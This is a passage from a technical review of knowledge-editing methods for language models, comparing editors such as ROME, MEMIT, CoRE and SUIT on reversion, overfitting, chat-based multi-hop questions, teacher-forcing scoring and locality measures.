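Overfitting and reversion both depend on attention in later layers, but they don't necessarily have the same cause. In overfitting, attention heads carry over too much of the edited content from the subject, while in reversion they carry over the old answer. Since a head's attention weights add up to 1, the added text may also draw attention away from the subject. If so, SADR, which limits attention to the subject, could reduce overfitting but increase reversion. Testing SADR on these prompts would show whether that happens.

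### When the context only hints at it

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built CHED, a benchmark that includes such hints. For an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, the context might be "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" They searched Wikidata for entities linked to the subject, the old object or the new object, and favoured rare words closely related to each. They then used GPT-4o mini to turn each word into a sentence of at most 20 words. The benchmark covers 21,782 edits from CounterFact.

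An edit passes only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and never mention the old one. The table shows results after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column measures how well the model retained facts about other subjects, and the unedited model scores 48.1 on it.

| Editor | No context | Context names old answer | Context has a word related to old answer | Other subjects |
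|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 34.7 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 47.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 14.7 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 34.8 |

MEMIT's success rate falls by 18 points when the context contains only a related word, so copying the old answer from the prompt can't explain all the failures. A word such as "FIBA" alone lowers it about as much as a full sentence containing the word, which fits the idea that surface cues matter.

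The strict scoring may overstate how often models revert, because a model that says Cook works for Amazon but used to work for Apple would fail. When Park, Choi and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT passed 86.5 percent of the time with related words, so in many of the failures over 50 tokens, the old answer probably appears later in the text.

This shorter test also included random words and random contexts as controls. MEMIT's success rate was 86.5 percent with related words, only slightly higher with random words (88.2 percent), and 92.4 percent with random contexts. The differences were larger when the context came as a user's message, with 73.9 percent for related words, 85.2 for random words and 87.4 for random contexts. Words related to the old answer therefore reduce success more than random text does, but mainly in the chat format.

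PMET and EMMET fit a trade-off between keeping the new answer and leaving other subjects unaffected. PMET protects other subjects best, but models edited with it return to the old answer most easily. EMMET's edits persist but damage much else, and they cut the model's average score on general tests from 49.9 to 7.4. CoRE, which Park, Choi and colleagues developed from MEMIT, doesn't fit this trade-off, because its edits persist better than MEMIT's in every context without doing more damage to other subjects.

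CoRE trains each edit with prefixes made from the subject, the old object and the new object, where MEMIT uses less relevant text. It also adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σₗ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖hᵢˡ − hⱼˡ‖²

Here hᵢˡ is the hidden state in layer l after prefix i, L is the number of layers, D is the number of components in a hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the edit's effect similar whatever text comes first. With related words, the prefixes alone raise success from 72.7 to 80.1 percent, and adding the penalty raises it to 83.1 percent.

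Park, Kim and Jo (2025) improved both kinds of score with their editor, SUIT. It removes from the subject's key the directions that many subjects share, then changes the hidden state along only two directions, which it trains to make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. On CHED, SUIT consistently outperformed the editors they compared it with. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it preserved 74.2 percent of known facts about other subjects, compared with 31.0 percent for AlphaEdit.

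Even with SUIT, removing more of the shared directions protects other facts but eventually weakens the edit. Together, SUIT and CoRE suggest that making the same change stronger or weaker reduces one problem but worsens the other, while a better-aimed change can reduce both. This conclusion applies to facts about other subjects and may not extend to the edited subject's other facts, where ROME and MEMIT overfit most.

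### A test that could decide the matter

To settle whether the faults share a cause, researchers would need to measure both on the same edits. If an edit changes Microsoft's founder from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, for example, they could ask where Microsoft is headquartered and count how often the model answers "Steve Jobs". They could then ask who founded it, in new wording and after a context that hints at Bill Gates, and count how often the old answer returns. SUIT's tests nearly do this, since they include both RippleEdits and CHED, but RippleEdits doesn't record how often a wrong answer is the edit target.

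The next step would be to apply one remedy at several strengths and repeat both counts. If surface cues cause both faults, the edits that overfit should also tend to revert, and making the edit depend less on those cues should reduce both. If there is a trade-off, the edits that overfit most should revert least, and reducing one fault should increase the other. If the faults are separate, a remedy could reduce one without changing the other. CoRE would be a good first remedy to test because it already reduces failures under added context. Running it on EVOKE's questions about the same subject would show how it affects overfitting.

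## Whether the failure appears when people chat with the model

Most of the tests so far use direct completion, while people usually send a model a message and read a full reply. Ye and colleagues argue that chat models learn to combine facts mainly from training on conversations, and that direct completion tests don't let them use that skill. When the researchers asked edited models multi-hop questions as ordinary messages, many of the replies contained correct reasoning from the new fact.

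### Multi-hop questions as ordinary messages

They used the four models and four editors from their EVOKE rerun, again making one edit at a time. The questions were EVOKE's multi-hop items. For example, after the edit that changes Spike Hughes's city of origin to Philadelphia, the user asks which famous food is associated with the city Hughes comes from. They put each question in the model's standard chat format, with no instruction to reason step by step.

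Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded every reply from 0 to 5 for factuality and fluency. A reply gets 5 for factuality if it clearly reasons from the new fact to a conclusion that follows from it. It gets 0 if it relies on the old fact, rejects the new one or is empty. These are the average factuality grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Unedited | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
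|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME's score of 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B is an average grade, not the percentage of correct answers. Of the replies, 56.7 percent got full marks and 24.2 percent got none, so the remaining 19 percent must have averaged about 2.4 out of 5. Ye and colleagues take this split as a sign that the model usually either completes the whole chain of reasoning or doesn't use the new fact at all. The model can also revert within a single reply. In one reply that scored 0, after a MEMIT edit, it stated the new fact, then withdrew it and answered from the old one.

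People graded 100 of the replies with the same rubric. Their average factuality grade was 3.17 out of 5, compared with the judge's 3.21, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.88. The judge therefore seems to apply the rubric much as a person would.

The rubric is less suited to measuring overfitting. It grades how well a reply uses the new fact, and has no separate category for giving the edit target as the final answer. A reply of just "Steve Jobs" to the question about the college would probably get 2, the grade for mentioning the new fact only shallowly. Some questions also have the same answer under the new fact as under the old one. One edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question is which language family it belongs to. The model's answer, Germanic, would have been correct before the edit too.

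Fine-tuning did much worse than ROME and MEMIT on every model. It lowered Mistral-7B's fluency score to 21.4, leaving the model barely able to write normal text. Some of the poor results elsewhere may be due to training text that didn't match the model's chat format. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that putting the text into that format raised fine-tuning's score for overlap with the reference answer from 43.22 to 71.34 percent.

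Ye and colleagues say their table lists the models in order of general ability, and factuality rises down the table with ROME and MEMIT. It doesn't rise steadily with fine-tuning or MEND. The order is also questionable, because Llama-3.1-8B usually beats Mistral-7B on standard benchmarks, and swapping them would break the pattern. With ROME, the half-billion-parameter model gets three quarters of Qwen3.5-9B's score, so much of the score seems to require only modest reasoning ability.

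### Why reasoning in steps can help

Their explanation treats each relation as a function that takes a subject and returns an object. The edit changes one value, founder(Microsoft), to Steve Jobs. The model already knows from its training that college(Steve Jobs) is Reed College, and it has a general skill for chaining such lookups:

answer = college(founder(Microsoft)) = college(Steve Jobs) = Reed College

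They call this compositional generalisation. The edit data alone don't determine the answer to the longer question, but the model's existing ability to chain facts favours the right one, so the editor doesn't have to teach that answer. This works only if the edit stores the new fact correctly and leaves the second fact and the ability to chain facts intact.

The replies give this account some support. Among Qwen3.5-9B's correct replies, 75 percent worked through the two facts in order before editing, and 81.3 percent did so after ROME. The others gave the final answer directly or gave it first and then explained it. These figures leave out incorrect replies, so they don't show that reasoning in steps made a correct answer more likely. The experiment also changed the format and the room to reason at the same time. A chat test that allowed only a short final answer would help separate their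 effects.

The shared-key explanation suggests why writing out the steps would help. Once the model has written "Steve Jobs", it can use his name to retrieve his college, and the edit has changed very little about what that name retrieves. The edit target is also the correct first step, so a strong tendency to produce it does no harm at that step.

Results on GPT-J, an older model, are consistent with this. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) counts a two-hop answer as overfitted if it becomes correct once the intermediate answer is removed. The rate reached 55.8 percent for GPT-J edited with ROME, compared with 3.2 percent for the unedited model. The edited model often had the right answer available but gave the edit target first.

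The contrast between chat and direct completion is smaller than Ye and colleagues' comparison makes it look. They compare their chat results with subject-overfitting rates above 50 percent, which come from different questions. On the same multi-hop questions as in chat, Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME preferred the target to the correct answer only 30 percent of the time in direct completion, which is consistent with a factuality score of 65.8 in chat.

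### The missing test: other facts about the same subject

The original complaint also covers simpler questions, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" Ye and colleagues tested these subject-specificity questions only by direct completion, and both chat scores use only the multi-hop questions. The chat scores therefore don't address their finding that, in the three larger models, ROME and MEMIT make the target beat the correct answer on about 51 to 75 percent of same-subject questions.

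Composition helps less here. The date isn't a fact about Steve Jobs, so naming him first doesn't help the model find it. The model has to get the date from its representation of Microsoft, which the edit has changed. In their account, subject overfitting means that the edit has damaged another function's value for Microsoft, so one of the conditions for composition fails.

A chat model might still do better than the direct test suggests. If its reply begins "Microsoft was founded in", the next words are much more likely to be a year than a person's name, though the year could be wrong. One published chat reply contains a related error. After an edit that changes the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, Qwen3.5-9B answers the multi-hop question correctly by listing the places where Tamil is an official language, but it gets another fact about the subject wrong by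 calling the play a "Tamil epic poem".

Two other studies suggest that damage to connected facts also occurs outside direct completion, though neither measures how often the edit target appears. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that ROME caused much more "factual drift" in longer passages than MEND or fine-tuning, and that the usual short tests didn't reveal it.

More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four current models on changed facts and tested connected facts with ordinary questions. Two facts count as connected if they share a subject or object, and the tests followed such links for up to five steps. The models had answered every test question correctly before the update but got about 36 percent wrong afterwards. Errors were most common on facts about widely referenced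 entities. The study used LoRA, so we can't infer from it how ROME or MEMIT would do.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could put EVOKE's 458 same-subject questions to the edited models as user messages and record whether each reply gives the correct answer, the edit target, or another wrong answer.

### When reasoning undoes the edit

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help edited models. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B, a larger model designed for reasoning, and tested it with and without a prompt to reason step by step. One of their datasets, FictBio, contains realistic updates such as new chief executives. Their locality questions are about neighbouring facts, apparently other facts about the edited entity, which makes this the nearest published test to the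 missing one. These are the percentages correct:

| Editor | Edited fact, answer only | Edited fact, with reasoning | Neighbouring facts, answer only | Neighbouring facts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 76.3 | 88.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 85.9 | 92.1 |

The unedited model answered 97.0 percent of the neighbouring questions correctly. Editing with ROME lowered that by about 21 points without reasoning and 8 points with it. The drop may be smaller with reasoning because the model is returning to its original answers, since reasoning also makes the edit itself almost disappear.

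Multi-hop answers didn't improve either. On MQuAKE-CF, a set of counterfactual edits, ROME's multi-hop accuracy fell from 11.7 percent without reasoning to 7.4 percent with it. These results are far worse than those in the chat experiment, but the setups differ a lot. Gao and colleagues made all the edits together, while Ye and colleagues made one at a time, which is what ROME is designed for. MQuAKE-CF questions can also depend on up to four edited facts.

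Gao and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning exposes the conflict between an implausible edit and the model's existing knowledge. In one case, a model trained with their own method recalled the edited fact about a man's marriage, then labelled it "fictional" and answered from its old knowledge. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that work with images, which can explicitly reject the edit in their written reasoning.

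Training can reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues present each new fact in a background story and train the model on multi-hop questions that depend on it. When they also trained it on the written reasoning, it answered 83.0 percent of the MQuAKE-CF multi-hop questions correctly. The choice of editor also matters. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *EngramEdit* that, with step-by-step prompting, their editor was nearly three times as accurate as its strongest rival on multi-hop questions in MQuAKE. The editor leaves the main network fixed and changes only a separate memory, which the model looks up using short sequences of tokens.

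The chat format can also weaken an edit directly. In Park and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, every editing method did worse when a sentence about the old answer came as a user's message.

### The opposite complaint: tests that supply part of the answer

Ye and colleagues think the usual tests make edited models look worse than they are, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) think the tests make the models look better than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, their paper, mainly criticizes how tests score the edited fact itself, especially when they use a procedure called teacher forcing.

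Suppose the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". Teacher forcing checks whether the model predicts "Horacio", then gives it "Horacio" and checks whether it predicts "Coppola", even if its own first word was wrong. In ordinary generation, the model has to continue from its own words:

- teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = argmax P(y | x, y*₁ … y*ⱼ₋₁)
- ordinary generation: ŷⱼ = argmax P(y | x, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁)

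Here x is the question, y* is the correct answer, ŷ is the model's prediction and j numbers the tokens.

(Calculating the probability of a complete answer also means feeding in its tokens. That doesn't inflate the result if the test multiplies the token probabilities, because the product is the model's actual probability of writing the answer. The trouble comes when a score counts or averages the tokens separately, since later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones.)

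Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model to correct its wrong answers. With realistic scoring, six editors averaged 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 percent under the usual tests. Scores varied widely between editors. Fine-tuning one layer (FT-M) reached 61.1 percent and ROME reached 58.5 percent, but GRACE reached only 1.2 percent.

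The new questions weren't the main reason for the fall. Across three models, the average on CounterFact also dropped, from 96.5 to 55.7 percent, when only the scoring changed. To find out why, they changed one part of the test at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
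| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points. Letting the answer run on lowers it by almost 23, because the usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and misses any errors after that. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Another answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

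The chat experiment avoids both problems because its judge graded whole replies that the models wrote themselves. But it tested only single edits. After 1,000 successive edits to QAEdit facts, the average success rate under realistic scoring was about 9 percent, and ROME's was 0.1 percent.

Some later work has adopted stricter scoring. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats ordinary generation as a core measure for this reason. But *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn* points out that a language-model judge grades only the text, so its scores can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

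### Do locality scores detect the damage?

A third criticism concerns how benchmarks test facts that an edit should leave unchanged. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark answers to 2,000 zsRE locality questions with the answers of unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two agreed on only 33 percent of the questions. Under teacher forcing, the model got 40.6 percent of the answer tokens right on the questions where they agreed and 37.6 percent where they disagreed. The score therefore depends very little on whether the model knows the fact.

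They propose comparing the model with its earlier self instead of with a fixed answer. One of their measures takes the k likeliest next tokens at the end of the question, before and after editing, and calculates the share that appears in both lists:

overlap = |Sₖ(before) ∩ Sₖ(after)| / k

To see which scores reflect damage, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 at once and varied the strength of the term that protects other knowledge over a 10,000-fold range. On CounterFact, the score from the usual comparison of the old and new objects stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 percent. Over the same range, the share of questions on which the most likely token stayed the same fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent. On zsRE, that share fell from 82.6 to 29.4 percent, while teacher-forced accuracy was slightly higher after every edit than before.

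Which of two editing methods does better can depend on the score used. On zsRE, PMET had higher teacher-forced accuracy than MEMIT (47.8 versus 43.3 percent), but it kept the same top token on only 13.1 percent of questions, compared with 46.0 percent for MEMIT.

The usual locality scores ranked ten editors very differently on the two datasets, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the new measures. This comparison is partly unfair to the old scores, because one of the two old comparisons uses a different metric on each dataset. The old score that uses the same metric on both had a correlation of 0.28, still far below the new measures. The new measures' response to the protection term is also unsurprising, since both concern how much the edit changes the model.

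This criticism affects the reassuring results about other subjects more than the evidence of subject overfitting. EVOKE's relation-specificity score also compares two chosen answers, so it could miss a change from the right answer to some third one. But on same-subject questions, the comparison shows a large shift towards the edit target, and the score's failure to detect other kinds of damage can't explain that shift.

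The overlap measure wouldn't be enough to determine what happens in chat, though. It records that a prediction changed, but not whether the new prediction is the edit target. A chat reply also often opens with a word such as "The", so its first token may give little information about the fact that follows.
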